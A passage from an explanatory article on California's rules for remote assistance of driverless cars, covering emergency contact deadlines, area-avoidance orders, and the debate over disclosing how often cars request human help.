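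The person who answers must have "situational awareness" of the car, so a call centre that only takes messages should not satisfy the rule. The DMV's definitions don't specify how much that person has to know. Knowing the car's location may be enough to send a tow truck, but the person would need to see the scene before telling a car to reverse past a fire hose.

The 30-second limit applies to reaching a human. The company must also have staff who can immobilize the car, move it as an official directs or let the official move it, but it has no deadline for clearing the road. The regular reports in the testing rules don't include how long emergency callers waited, so the DMV may have to rely on complaints to find out whether companies keep their promise.

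Emergency officials can also tell companies to keep their cars out of an area. A company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area within two minutes of receiving the message, though a car stuck behind a fire engine may take much longer to get out. The rule resembles what San Francisco's emergency services had asked of Waymo. It gives companies 30 business days to set up the connection after an official asks for it.

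### Why companies do not publish how often their cars ask

California's regular testing reports don't include the number of requests for help. An immobilization report shows only whether remote assistance tried to move a car before someone had to drive or retrieve it, so it leaves out the cases in which remote assistance worked.

All seven companies that Senator Markey questioned refused to disclose this number. The commercial argument for secrecy is that rivals could use it to judge how mature a company's software is and how much labour each mile requires. Californian law gives this argument some weight, since companies can redact trade secrets from the public versions of their DMV submissions. The argument is less persuasive for Waymo, which has already disclosed its weekly mileage and the number of agents on duty, so a rival can estimate the labour per mile from those figures.

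A better argument is that a raw rate would mislead people, as miles per disengagement did. Suppose one fleet sends 20 requests per 1,000 miles, 18 about whether the car is clean or empty and two about hazards. Another sends five, all about hazards. The first fleet asks four times as often overall but less than half as often about hazards. Even then, the second fleet isn't necessarily less safe. It could be driving on harder streets, or it could be safer because it asks for help more readily.

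Companies would also have to agree on what to count. Waymo's cars resolve most of their requests before an agent replies, so counting every request would make the cars look more dependent on humans than they are, but counting only the answers they used would leave out most requests. Publishing a rate could also push companies to make their cars ask for help less often, with the dangers described earlier.

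The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey argues that the public deserves to know how autonomous the cars are. It finds Tesla's refusal especially worrying, partly because the company sells a product called "Full Self-Driving" that needs constant human supervision.

How often a car asks for help is a poor measure of its autonomy, because a car that asks about every puddle it is unsure of may be safer than one that never asks. The stronger reason to disclose the number of requests is that it helps show how common errors are. Two known wrong answers from Waymo's agents would be alarming among 2,000 answers about traffic signals, but much less so among two million. Without the number of requests, regulators also cannot judge whether 70 agents are enough for an ordinary evening, let alone a blackout.

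These arguments are compatible if companies report more than a single rate. They could divide requests by subject, such as signals, closed lanes, objects and water, and state whether the car was moving when it sent the request. For each group, they could report the miles driven, the time to a usable answer, how often the ADS rejected answers and how often a later review found answers to be wrong. The DMV could receive the full figures in confidence and publish totals. Reviewers would still have to search ordinary drives for times when the car should have requested help but didn't.

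### A bill in Washington and a challenge in California

No federal standards govern remote assistance, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, which has announced a bill that would create some. The bill's reporting rules would matter most for the third invented event, especially whether companies had to report wrong answers that caused no crash.

California's rules may not survive unchanged. Covington reports that the California Teamsters, a union, have vowed to take legal action and that leading state and federal politicians have promised to overturn the rules. The firm also sees a possible conflict with NHTSA's authority over vehicle design, because the rules require equipment such as the two-way voice link. If a court found such a conflict, California could lose part of the system that lets a firefighter beside a stranded car speak to someone who can move it.
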